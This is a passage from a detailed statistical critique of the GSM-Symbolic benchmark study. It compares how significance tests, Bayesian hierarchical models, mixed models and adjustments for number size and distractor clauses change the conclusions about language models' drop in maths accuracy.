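| D | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Three of the four are significant without a correction, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

Holm's smaller multipliers still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent. Suppose three of the four language models are unaffected. When the procedure reaches the first of these in the sorted list, at least three p-values remain, so it multiplies by at least 3. A false positive therefore requires one of the three to have a p-value below 0.05/3. The chance of that is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5 percent. This limit holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters for GSM-Symbolic because all 20 language models answered the same questions.

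A corrected p-value cannot be smaller than the one before it in the list. In the first version of the re-analysis, three language models had p-values of about 0.012. Multiplying the first by 16 gives a corrected value of 0.188. Multiplying the other two by 15 and 14 would give smaller values, so their corrected values are also 0.188.

Fang and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (last column), which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results rather than the chance of getting any. That is reasonable for a survey of many user attributes, where a few errors would do little damage, but less suitable when a single significant result would be enough to support the main claim.

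Długosz and colleagues chose Holm over Bonferroni so that their critique would not unfairly penalise marginal but real effects. A stricter correction favours their argument, because it leaves fewer language models with a significant fall. They also publish uncorrected p-values, because their main interest is how individual language models fail. A researcher who had picked Meta-Llama-3-8B in advance could use its uncorrected p-value of 0.026, but someone who scans 20 language models for low p-values should use the corrected one.

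### Priors in place of p-values

A Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution for the effect instead of a p-value. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework and software for doing this with hierarchical models. A single task in some benchmarks for AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 data points.

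The software draws thousands of values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of guided random walk. It runs four separate walks, and if they settle in different places, the result is unusable. This check serves the same purpose as a failed-fit warning in maximum likelihood estimation.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates Claude's accuracy at 47 percent for coding (95 percent interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent for reasoning (83 to 85). Averaging all the answers gives about 78 percent, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the estimates for the two domains.

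Luettgau and colleagues write that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their Bayesian intervals and encourage overconfidence. But they compare one standard error with a 95 percent interval, which is about twice as wide by definition. The conventional 95 percent intervals for the two domain scores are 44 to 50 and 83 to 85, practically the same as theirs. With thousands of answers, the Bayesian model makes almost no difference to these scores.

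It makes a large difference in small samples, where the prior strongly influences the estimates. The prior in this example assumes that domains differ very little, with a typical spread of about 0.1 in log-odds, or around two percentage points. Suppose Claude had answered only 20 questions in each domain and got 9 right in coding and 17 in reasoning. The raw gap would be 40 points, but with this prior the estimates would be only about two points apart. They would be stable, as Luettgau and colleagues promise, but mostly because of the prior. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors on the grounds that analysts state them openly, so other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting, to see whether it implies anything absurd.

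The choice of prior would also matter for Meta-Llama-3-8B. Combining the Wald estimate with a normal prior for b1 with mean zero and standard deviation 1 moves the odds ratio from 0.50 to 0.53 and gives a 98.6 percent probability that alteration lowers accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the odds ratio is 0.93 and the probability is 77 percent. An analyst who expects tiny perturbation effects needs far more than 100 templates to be convinced otherwise.

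HiBayES also includes a rule for concluding that two language models perform equally well, which a p-value can't establish. They count as equivalent if one language model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too loose, because a language model with 10 right answers out of 20 has an interval of roughly 30 to 70 percent, which would make it equivalent to one that scores 65 percent on 5,000 questions. It is better to calculate the posterior for the difference in accuracy and check how much of it lies within a margin too small to matter.

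Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. The argument is sound where partial pooling pulls extreme estimates towards the rest, since this shrinks lucky results. The amount of protection depends on what the model pools. Their last example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. That model gives each combination of language model and difficulty its own prior for the effect of reasoning effort, so it does little pooling across these estimates. A reader who picks out the most striking one therefore still runs much of the usual risk of picking a fluke.

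## GSM-Symbolic tested again

Two teams have re-analysed the main GSM-Symbolic result, the fall in scores from the original questions to the variants. For their ICLR blog post, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov had only each model's published score on the 100 originals and its published average over the 50 variant sets. They found significant falls in three of 25 models. Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of those models again so they could match every original with its own variants, and found significant falls in eight.

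### Tests on the published totals

The post uses Fisher's exact test for each model, which requires only the numbers of right and wrong answers on the originals and on the variants. Phi-2 got 53 originals right and 47 wrong, and about 2,070 variants right and 2,930 wrong. If altering the questions made no difference, the originals would be like 100 answers picked at random from all 5,100, of which about 42 percent are right. A random pick would give a result at least as unusual as 53 right answers about 2 percent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. Fisher's test doesn't rely on the normal curve, but like the unpaired z-test it treats all the answers as independent, ignoring the pairing between originals and variants.

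Gemma-7b (50.0 to 25.6 percent), Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 (42.0 to 30.5) and Phi-2 (53.0 to 41.4) did significantly worse on the variants. Llama3-8b did significantly better (61.0 to 74.6). The other 21 models showed no significant difference.

Most of those 21 still scored a little lower on the variants, so the post also tested models together. Because many of the 25 are versions of one another, it used two sets of seven less closely related models, one with the largest recent model from each family and one with the smallest. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a copy of the post on its author's newsletter, lists both sets. Phi-3.5-mini, Mathstral, and the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B are in both. The set of largest models also includes Gemma2-27b-it, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the set of smallest models includes Gemma2-2b-it, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini.

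The post compared the scores within each set with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the seven changes by size, ignoring their direction, and here the ranks of the rises are added up. In the larger set only Llama rose, by 0.6 points. That is the second-smallest change, so the sum is 2. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 2⁷ = 128 patterns of rises and falls would be equally likely, and three of them give a sum of 2 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/128 = 0.023, and the two-sided p-value is 0.047. In the smaller set o1-mini rose as well, which brings the sum to 3 and the two-sided p-value to 0.078.

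The difference between p-values of 0.047 and 0.078 means very little. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points, or about five answers in 5,000. If it had risen by 0.1 points instead, the p-value for the larger set would also be 0.078.

A more serious problem is that all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have unusually convenient numbers, every model will tend to do worse on the variants, even if the models are unrelated. The Wilcoxon test treats the models as a sample but the questions as fixed, which is Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again. The post calls its evidence for a general drop in performance weak, and the shared questions are another reason to agree.

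### Was the spread surprising?

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it notable that scores varied at all among the 50 variant sets, since every version of a question requires the same steps. The ICLR post replies that the variation would be surprising only if a model that solves one version of a question had to solve them all. A model that sets up every problem correctly can still make arithmetic mistakes on some of the numbers.

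To show this, the post gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini simple addition problems such as 147 + 562. Both models got worse as the numbers got longer. Each additional digit in either number multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.66 for Llama and 0.77 for Phi. Each carry multiplied Llama's odds by a further 0.81. The post concludes that carrying hurts both models, but its regression shows no clear effect for Phi (p = 0.64).

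The post is well supported here, since scores on sets that share their templates vary even less than scores on independent questions would. It is less convincing about the harder versions of the benchmark. The spread grows when problems have extra clauses, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming harder. The post calls it a trivial consequence of lower scores, because the variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50 percent. For the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, two added clauses lower the average score from 79.1 to 41.8 percent. By the textbook formula for 100 independent questions, the standard deviation should rise from 4.1 to 4.9 points, but the published figure rises much more, from 3.0 to 6.0. A standard deviation of 6.0 is also higher than 100 independent answers would usually produce at any accuracy, since the formula's maximum is 5.0.

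### Five pairs with the same score

Two of the four significant results from Fisher's test probably come from an error in the published table. The table lists base models, which have learned only to continue text, separately from their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests. In five of the seven pairs, both rows have the same average score and standard deviation on the standard variants. The re-run gives very different scores for most of these pairs.

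| Pair | Published variant score, both versions | Re-run, base | Re-run, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 8.2 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.6 | 47.7 | 22.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.1 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 61.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 47.4 | 69.9 |

In all five pairs, the published score is closer to the re-run score of the instruction-tuned version. The most likely explanation is that someone entered the instruction-tuned model's result in both rows.

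Other columns of the table support the same conclusion. The base Gemma-7B scored slightly higher on problems with an added clause (26.0 percent) than on the standard variants (25.6 percent), whereas every other open model did worse on the longer problems. The base Gemma2-9B scored lower on problems with one clause removed (71.2 percent) than on the standard variants (79.1 percent), although the shorter problems should be easier.

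For Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, the scores on the originals do differ between the two versions. Fisher's test therefore seems to have compared the base model's score on the originals with the other version's score on the variants. That would explain Llama-3-8B's odd improvement of 13.6 points when the questions changed. In the re-run, its score fell by 7.56 points. The score of the base Gemma-7B, which had the largest published fall of the 25 models, fell by only 0.3 points.

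Without the five doubtful base-model rows, two of 20 models (Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) are significantly worse by Fisher's test, and none are significantly better. The Wilcoxon results don't change, since neither set of seven includes any of the five base models.

### Running the models again

Długosz and colleagues left out the four OpenAI models for practical and economic reasons and one Phi-3 model because of technical problems. They gave the other 20 models the original prompt and fitted a GLMM to each. Nineteen of the 20 were less accurate on the variants, and the drop was significant for eight. After the Holm correction for 20 tests, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

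The table shows six of the models. The last column gives an unpaired z-test on the same accuracies for comparison.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (95% interval) | GLMM p-value | Holm-corrected | z-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (0.13–0.39) | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.11–0.79) | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.026 |
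| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.25–0.91) | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.13 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.22–0.91) | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.078 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.48 (0.21–1.07) | 0.078 | 0.864 | 0.096 |
| gemma-7b | 48.0% | 47.7% | 0.98 (0.53–1.71) | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.95 |

Phi-2 stands out from the other models. Its odds of a right answer fall by more than three quarters, and the whole interval for the odds ratio is far below 1. However, the bootstrap can't support a corrected p-value of less than 0.001. With 2,000 refits, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, and multiplying by 20 to correct it gives 0.02, so the bootstrap can only show that the corrected value is below about 0.02. That is still significant, and the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.00004 for phi-2, which leaves little doubt about the drop.

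The other seven significant falls range from 6.9 to 8.5 points. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points and just missed the threshold, while Mathstral's fell by 6.9 and just passed it (p = 0.042). Their odds ratios are nearly equal (0.48 and 0.47). A slightly different set of templates could therefore easily change the count of eight significant falls.

### From 19 falls to two

The number of models judged to have a real drop in accuracy depends heavily on the method. All counts below use the 20 pairs of accuracies from the re-run.

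| Method | Models with a fall |
|---|---|
| Any lower score on the variants | 19 |
| One-sample t-test | 17 |
| Original score more than one standard deviation above the variant average | 15 |
| Quick paired test, using the spread of the 50 sets | 9 |
| GLMM with cluster bootstrap | 8 |
| Unpaired z-test | 2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the one-standard-deviation criterion in their main text and added the t-test in an appendix. The t-test compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the variant scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.2/√50, or 0.45 points. The fall of 7.56 points is about 17 times the standard error. In the re-run, the t-test also gives a significant rise for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

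The t-test treats the original score as an exact number, but the originals have only one set of names and numbers, so their score is as subject to luck as that of any single variant set. If someone drew a 51st set of variants in the same way as the other 50 and tested it against them, the t-test would find a significant difference about 78 percent of the time by chance alone. The simpler criterion, whether the original score is more than one standard deviation above the average, is less misleading. If the originals were an ordinary set, they would meet it about 16 percent of the time, or for about three models in 20.

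The GLMM finds fewer significant drops than either of these because it accounts for chance variation in the original score. The standard error of a drop is typically around three points, so a drop generally has to be six or seven points to be significant.

The unpaired z-test errs in the opposite direction because it does not account for the shared templates. For gemma-2b, the score falls by 7.0 points and the unpaired standard error is 4.0, so z is 1.8. The 50 variant scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which does not include variation in template difficulty. Using this as the standard error gives z = 2.6.

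The same quick calculation for all 20 models finds significant falls in nine, the GLMM's eight plus Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Leaving aside gemma-2-2b, whose fit failed, the same nine were significant in the first version of the re-run. Nearly all the GLMM's advantage over the z-test therefore comes from pairing, which doesn't need a mixed model. The bootstrap probably excludes Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct because it resamples the templates, while the quick calculation treats these 100 as fixed.

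Which two models the z-test finds significant depends on how it estimates variance. The version used here estimates the variance of each score separately and finds significant differences for phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini. Another common version combines all the answers to estimate a single success rate, since the two rates are equal under the null hypothesis. This raises Phi-3.5-mini's p-value from 0.026 to 0.063 and lowers gemma-2b's from 0.078 to 0.035, so the significant pair becomes phi-2 and gemma-2b. Fisher's exact test gives the same pair. The versions differ because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 answers to the original questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 87 percent on those questions implies a smaller variance than its combined rate of about 80 percent, while gemma-2b's score of 19 percent implies a larger variance than its combined rate of 12 percent.

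### Published scores and re-run scores

The two studies gave the models the same questions but often got different scores. The largest differences were 22 points on the originals (gemma-2-2b), 27 on the variants (Meta-Llama-3-8B) and 24 in the fall from originals to variants (gemma-7b). The re-run showed no overall tendency to find smaller falls, since its falls were on average only half a point smaller than the published ones and the differences had a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

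Długosz and colleagues suspect that the results differed mainly because the models had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't state which versions they had downloaded, so the re-run used the latest ones. Small differences in the prompt, such as a trailing space, or in how the software generated the answers could also have contributed.

The duplicated rows better explain the three largest gaps, which all involve base models from the five pairs. Leaving out those five base models reduces the largest difference from 27 points to 8 on the variants and from 22 to 11 on the originals. It also reduces the standard deviation of the differences in the fall from 8.3 points to about 4.4.

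The remaining differences between the published results and the re-run are still considerable. Phi-2's fall was 11.6 points in the published results and 20.3 in the re-run. Both used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the difference. If both studies contributed equally to the remaining differences, the details of each study's setup would typically shift its estimate of a fall by about three points. That error is about as large as the standard error from the choice of questions, and none of the p-values above include it.

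It is therefore reassuring when a fall is significant in both studies, as it is for phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, using Fisher's test on the published scores and the GLMM on the re-run. On the re-run scores alone, Mistral's fall was 8.5 points (p = 0.025, or 0.432 after correction).

### The original authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered the blog post in a revised version of their paper, which still contains the duplicated rows. They concede that their results would not be significant under the post's assumptions, which is slightly too strong, since the post did find three significant falls. They write that they don't believe "extensive statistical testing adds significant value" to the paper's main focus, and leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

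Mirzadeh and colleagues' main objection is about what it means to reason. The post treats each answer as a weighted coin toss with the same chance of success for every question. They reply that a person will solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether they understand it. They imagine a student who can do grade-school maths but not high-school maths and takes a test with ten questions of each kind. The student would score 50 percent on every such test, so describing each answer as the toss of a fair coin would be misleading.

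By this standard, a model that solves an original question should solve every variant in which only the names have changed, and a model that fails the original should fail them all. Gemma2-9B doesn't behave this way, and other models reportedly follow a similar pattern. The comparison uses names-only variants to exclude arithmetic mistakes. People make occasional slips too, but these are expected to be very rare on such simple problems.

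The objection to a single success rate is fair, and the post says that a separate rate for each template would be more realistic. The GLMM's random intercept lets the rate vary by template, so the model can also describe the student in the example, who would have an extremely large variance between templates.

The argument concerns consistency, meaning whether a model answers different versions of one question equally well. It doesn't show that scores fall, because a model can be inconsistent without doing better on the originals than on the variants. Rejecting perfect consistency also doesn't require a t-test, since a single question that the model gets right in one version and wrong in another is enough.

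In the re-run, a model could have almost no perturbation effect and still be inconsistent across versions of the same template. Gemma-7b's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but it got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on just ten of the 100 templates, the fewest of any of the 20 models. Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 20 points, did so on 16.

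## Significant effects with causes other than reasoning

Phi-2 scored 20 points lower when re-run on variants of the questions, a far larger drop than chance can explain. But a drop caused by harder arithmetic in the variants would produce an equally small p-value.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits from the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants, then compared the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The variants have the larger numbers. The test's statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two collections in the share of numbers at or below any one value. Here D was 0.12 (p < 0.001), or 12 percentage points.

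The test does not account for the shared templates, but this hardly matters here because the shift is a fact about these particular questions rather than an estimate from a sample.

Długosz and colleagues see the shift as contradicting the GSM-Symbolic paper, which states that "the range of numbers does not increase significantly". The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because that sentence comes from the caption of a chart about the number of digits in final answers, not in the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they widened the ranges slightly because some templates would otherwise have had too few valid combinations of values.

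They considered this harmless because modern models calculate accurately with numbers of this size. As evidence, they checked the equations in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found 98.9 percent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference grows because a problem usually needs several calculations. If a problem needs four and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right is 95.7 percent on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on GSM-Symbolic. That gap of 2.3 points is a noticeable part of this model's drop in accuracy, which was 7.9 points in the published results and 3.4 in the re-run.

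Slips explain much less of the result on the harder problems with two added clauses. Gemma2-9B got 97.1 percent of the equations in these problems right. At that rate, even if each problem took eight equations, it would finish 79 percent of the problems without a slip, but it scored 41.8 percent.

The ICLR post found a clear case of shifted numbers in the template that the GSM-Symbolic paper uses as its illustration. In the original question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original question.

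The post used its addition tests to estimate how often a model would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate is 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's published fall of 5.9 points. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the smaller ranges change the estimate by only 0.8 points.

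This is one template out of 100, and the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too pessimistic. The model solved 87 percent of the original questions in the re-run, so if it slipped on 13 percent of three-step problems with small numbers, those slips would account for almost all of its errors.

### Adding number size to the mixed model

To measure the effect of number size across all the templates, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a digit load:

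γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum runs over the whole numbers written in digits in the question. Multiplying one of them by ten adds 1 to γ. The original toy question contains 62, 31, 8 and 9, so its digit load is 5.1. One of its variants contains 238, 71, 47 and 30, which gives 7.4. The measure leaves out fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it doesn't record whether an addition involves carrying.

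A second GLMM includes the digit load, measured from its average, as another fixed effect:

logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × Variant + b2 × (γ − average γ) + u(template)

b2 is estimated mostly from the 50 variants of each template, which need the same steps but contain numbers of different sizes. The perturbation effect b1 now compares an original with a variant with the same digit load. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of digit load multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. The toy variant has 2.2 more units than its original, which alone would roughly halve the odds.

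Długosz and colleagues fitted this GLMM to the eight models with significant falls. The table shows the odds ratio for the perturbation effect before and after adjustment, with p-values in brackets.

| Model | Before | After | Odds ratio per unit of digit load |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) | 0.76 (0.003) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) | 0.74 (0.001) |
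| gemma-2b | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) | 0.85 (0.065) |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) | 1.04 (0.722) |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) | 0.90 (0.260) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) | 1.09 (0.463) |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) | 0.88 (0.045) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) | 0.77 (0.002) |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant after the adjustment, so Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of those four.

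### Losing significance without losing the effect

The evidence for this conclusion is weak for gemma-2b, because its odds ratio moves only from 0.42 to 0.49 as its p-value crosses the significance threshold. Mathstral has the same odds ratio of 0.49 after the adjustment and is still significant. Phi-2's effect shrinks by about a fifth in log-odds, as do those of gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, but its odds ratio was so far from 1 before the adjustment that its result stays significant.

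*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) states the general point in its title. The point applies even when the p-values are far from the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The corresponding z-scores are 1.3 and 2.8. If they come from two independent experiments of the same size, the results differ by 1.5/√2, or about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. A difference at least that large arises by chance more than a quarter of the time.

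The two odds ratios for gemma-2b come from the same answers, so this formula doesn't apply to them. The best test would record the change in b1 in each bootstrap resample and check how often it falls on either side of zero. Długosz and colleagues don't report this, but their table allows a rough substitute. Adding digit load to the GLMM should change b1 by about b2 times the average difference in digit load between variants and originals. In five of the eight models, the published figures fit a difference of about one unit. The change in b1 is therefore about as uncertain as b2, and the p-value for b2 is an approximate test of the change.

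By this test, the evidence that number size explains part of the fall is strong for phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral, borderline for gemma-7b-it and weak for gemma-2b. This ranking doesn't match which models lost significance, since gemma-2b did and phi-2 did not. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half of the effect in log-odds, and Mistral's effect shrinks by about 40 percent. Number size explains almost none of the fall for gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Meta-Llama-3-8B.

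The size of the numbers in a problem may also affect more than a model's arithmetic. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, made templates from 250 GSM8K training questions. They generated 1,000 easy variants of each, with numbers up to 99, and 1,000 hard variants, with numbers up to 9,999. To classify mistakes, they had another language model replace the numbers in each wrong solution with variables. They counted the mistake as a calculation error if the resulting formula was correct and as a reasoning error otherwise.

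| Averages for six models | Originals | Easy variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 68% | 36% |
| Calculation errors | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| Reasoning errors | 10% | 14% | 19% |

Calculation errors increased most, but reasoning errors also nearly doubled. Some of the increase in reasoning errors is probably an artefact, because the replacement step worked only about 90 percent of the time and a failure can make a calculation error look like a reasoning error. If that happened in a tenth of cases, it would explain about half of the increase on the hard variants. The rest suggests that larger numbers also make models more likely to choose the wrong steps. If so, adjusting for digit load would remove some reasoning errors along with the calculation errors.

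### Four other prompts

To find out why scores fell, Długosz and colleagues also changed the prompt. They kept the eight solved examples but rewrote the solutions in four ways. One version uses simple step-by-step language. Another adds the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution", which should help a model keep track of quantities. The other two ask for a Python function, one short and one with the same three-part structure, so that a computer does the arithmetic.

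They tested these prompts on the eight models with significant falls. Of the 32 combinations of model and prompt, only four gave a significant fall. The table shows the fall in percentage points for phi-2 and the average fall for the other seven models.

| Prompt | phi-2 | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.3 | 7.7 |
| Simple language | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Structured language | 17.0 | 1.3 |
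| Short Python | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| Structured Python | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Długosz and colleagues infer several types of failure from these patterns. They attribute phi-2's fall to weak arithmetic, because it disappears when the model writes code. This is their best-supported diagnosis. Phi-2's score on the variants rises from 39.7 percent with the original prompt to 66.6 percent with the short Python prompt, while its score on the originals barely changes (60 to 63 percent). But phi-2 left many questions unanswered only with the original prompt, so part of its fall may come from the format.

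One proposed explanation for gemma-2b's results is fragile variable binding, or trouble tracking which number belongs to which object. The model scores significantly lower on the variants than on the originals with simple language, but not with structured headings. However, the gap closes mainly because the score on the originals drops from 21 to 12 percent, while the score on the variants rises only from 10.9 to 14.5 percent. If the headings helped the model track quantities, both scores should have risen.

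They conclude that gemma-2-9b and Mathstral rely on patterns learned in training, since these models have a significant fall only with the original prompt and number size doesn't explain the fall. But gemma-2-9b's odds ratio is 0.43 with the original prompt and 0.50 with simple language, so here too the effect lost significance while changing little.

Meta-Llama-3-8B's score on the variants drops from 47.4 percent to 16.6 percent with simple language and 13.2 percent with structured language, and many of its answers are empty. Długosz and colleagues compare this to dual-task interference in psychology, where people do worse when they perform two tasks at once. Here the tasks would be solving the problem and following an unfamiliar format. This would explain low scores in general, but not the gap between originals and variants. They present all these diagnoses as hypotheses that researchers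 would have to check by examining the models' internal workings.

### Retesting only the significant models

The new prompts may have helped less than the table suggests, because the retest covered only models that had already shown a large fall. An observed fall is partly real and partly luck, and choosing the largest falls favours models that had bad luck. Some of that bad luck won't recur in a second test, so the average fall should shrink even if the new prompts have no effect.

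The GSM-Symbolic results show how strong this selection effect could be. With the original prompt, the falls of the 19 models other than phi-2 average 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3, which is about the standard error of one model's fall. Suppose all 19 had the same true fall of 4.5 points and a standard error of 3.3. An observed fall would be significant if it exceeded 6.5 points, which would happen for about five of the 19. Those five would average 8.5 points. In an independent retest they would average about 4.5, and most would no longer be significant.

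This example is approximate. The 19 models answered the same questions, which makes their falls more alike than independent results would be, so some of the variation between them is probably real. The retest reused the questions, so luck in the choice of questions carries over and selection should cause less shrinkage than in the example.

Selection could still explain most of the reduction in the average fall from 7.7 to 3.5 points with the simple-language prompt. With the other three prompts, the average fall is between 0 and 1.3 points, which suggests that the prompts had some effect beyond selection. But the structured-language prompt, which leaves the arithmetic to the model, reduces the average fall about as much as the Python prompts do, so the results for these seven models don't isolate arithmetic as the cause.

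The obvious remedy is to retest all 20 models. Długosz and colleagues do report estimates for one model with only a small fall, gemma-2-2b. A failed fit had made that fall look significant in the first version of their paper. The model's perturbation effect was −0.32 in log-odds with the original prompt and averaged −0.31 with the other four. The effect did not shrink, as the selection explanation predicts for a model whose original fall was unremarkable, although one model is weak evidence.

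### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Chance is an even less plausible explanation for the NoOp results, where Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause meant to be irrelevant to the answer. In the ICLR post, all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp than on the originals by Fisher's exact test. The Wilcoxon test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.016 for each of the post's two sets of seven models. All seven scores fell in each set, which produces the smallest p-value possible with seven models (2/128). Even OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 25 on NoOp, dropped from 96.0 to 77.4 percent.

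Some of the mistakes are hard to excuse. One problem asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. O1-preview applied the 10 percent reduction anyway. In another problem, someone buys ten loaves of bread and ten muffins, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. O1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39 instead of $60, though a careful person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation.

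A re-run in March 2026 tested how much this ambiguity matters, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions (ten variants of each template), of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 of the 945 (12.4 percent) irrelevant.

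With all 945 questions, the drops were close to those in the original paper. With the 117 that passed, they were between 0 and 2 points, and none differed significantly from zero. In one rejected clause, officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers, which could well change the total. In one that passed, a discount applied to orders of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer.

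The comparison is informative because GPT-4o was also in the original study, where its score fell from 95.0 to 63.1 percent. Improvements in newer models therefore can't explain why it did well on the audited questions. The sample of 117 questions is small, but it is large enough to detect a fall of 30 points, which would mean about 35 extra mistakes. A real fall of a few points could go undetected.

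The choice of auditor is a bigger weakness. If language models share a tendency to treat clauses as relevant when people would not, GPT-5.5 would reject the questions that mislead other models, and the fall would disappear even if people found the rejected clauses plainly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 36 percent of the questions when it did the audit, and its agreement with GPT-5.5 was modest (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor, but a human audit would be more convincing.

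Ambiguity probably explains much of the original NoOp result, but there is also evidence that irrelevant information harms models' performance. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built problems from graphs of the required steps, which let them control exactly which information was irrelevant. The distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

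Another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues complicates their own explanation. Before each NoOp question, they showed models eight solved variants of the same problem without the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than it had without these examples. The researchers took this as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning. But the ICLR post points out that a model that only copied patterns should have found the task easy, since the prompt showed it the correct pattern eight times.

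### Arithmetic slips and reasoning

How much these other causes matter depends partly on whether an arithmetic error is a failure of reasoning. The ICLR post divides a word problem into two tasks, translating the text into operations and carrying them out. It counts only the first as reasoning and suggests giving models a calculator. Długosz and colleagues take a similar view. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, so they tried to keep the numbers close to the originals.

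One argument for counting arithmetic slips as reasoning failures is that people rarely make them on sums this simple, as Mirzadeh and colleagues point out. Long addition is also a procedure with steps, and a model that can't follow it reliably arguably lacks some of what people mean by reasoning.

A single answer can contain both an arithmetic slip and a failure to understand the question. In the toy variant with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and declared that the problem contained an error. The addition mistake is a slip, but the second mistake comes from misunderstanding the question and would have led to a wrong answer even with a calculator.

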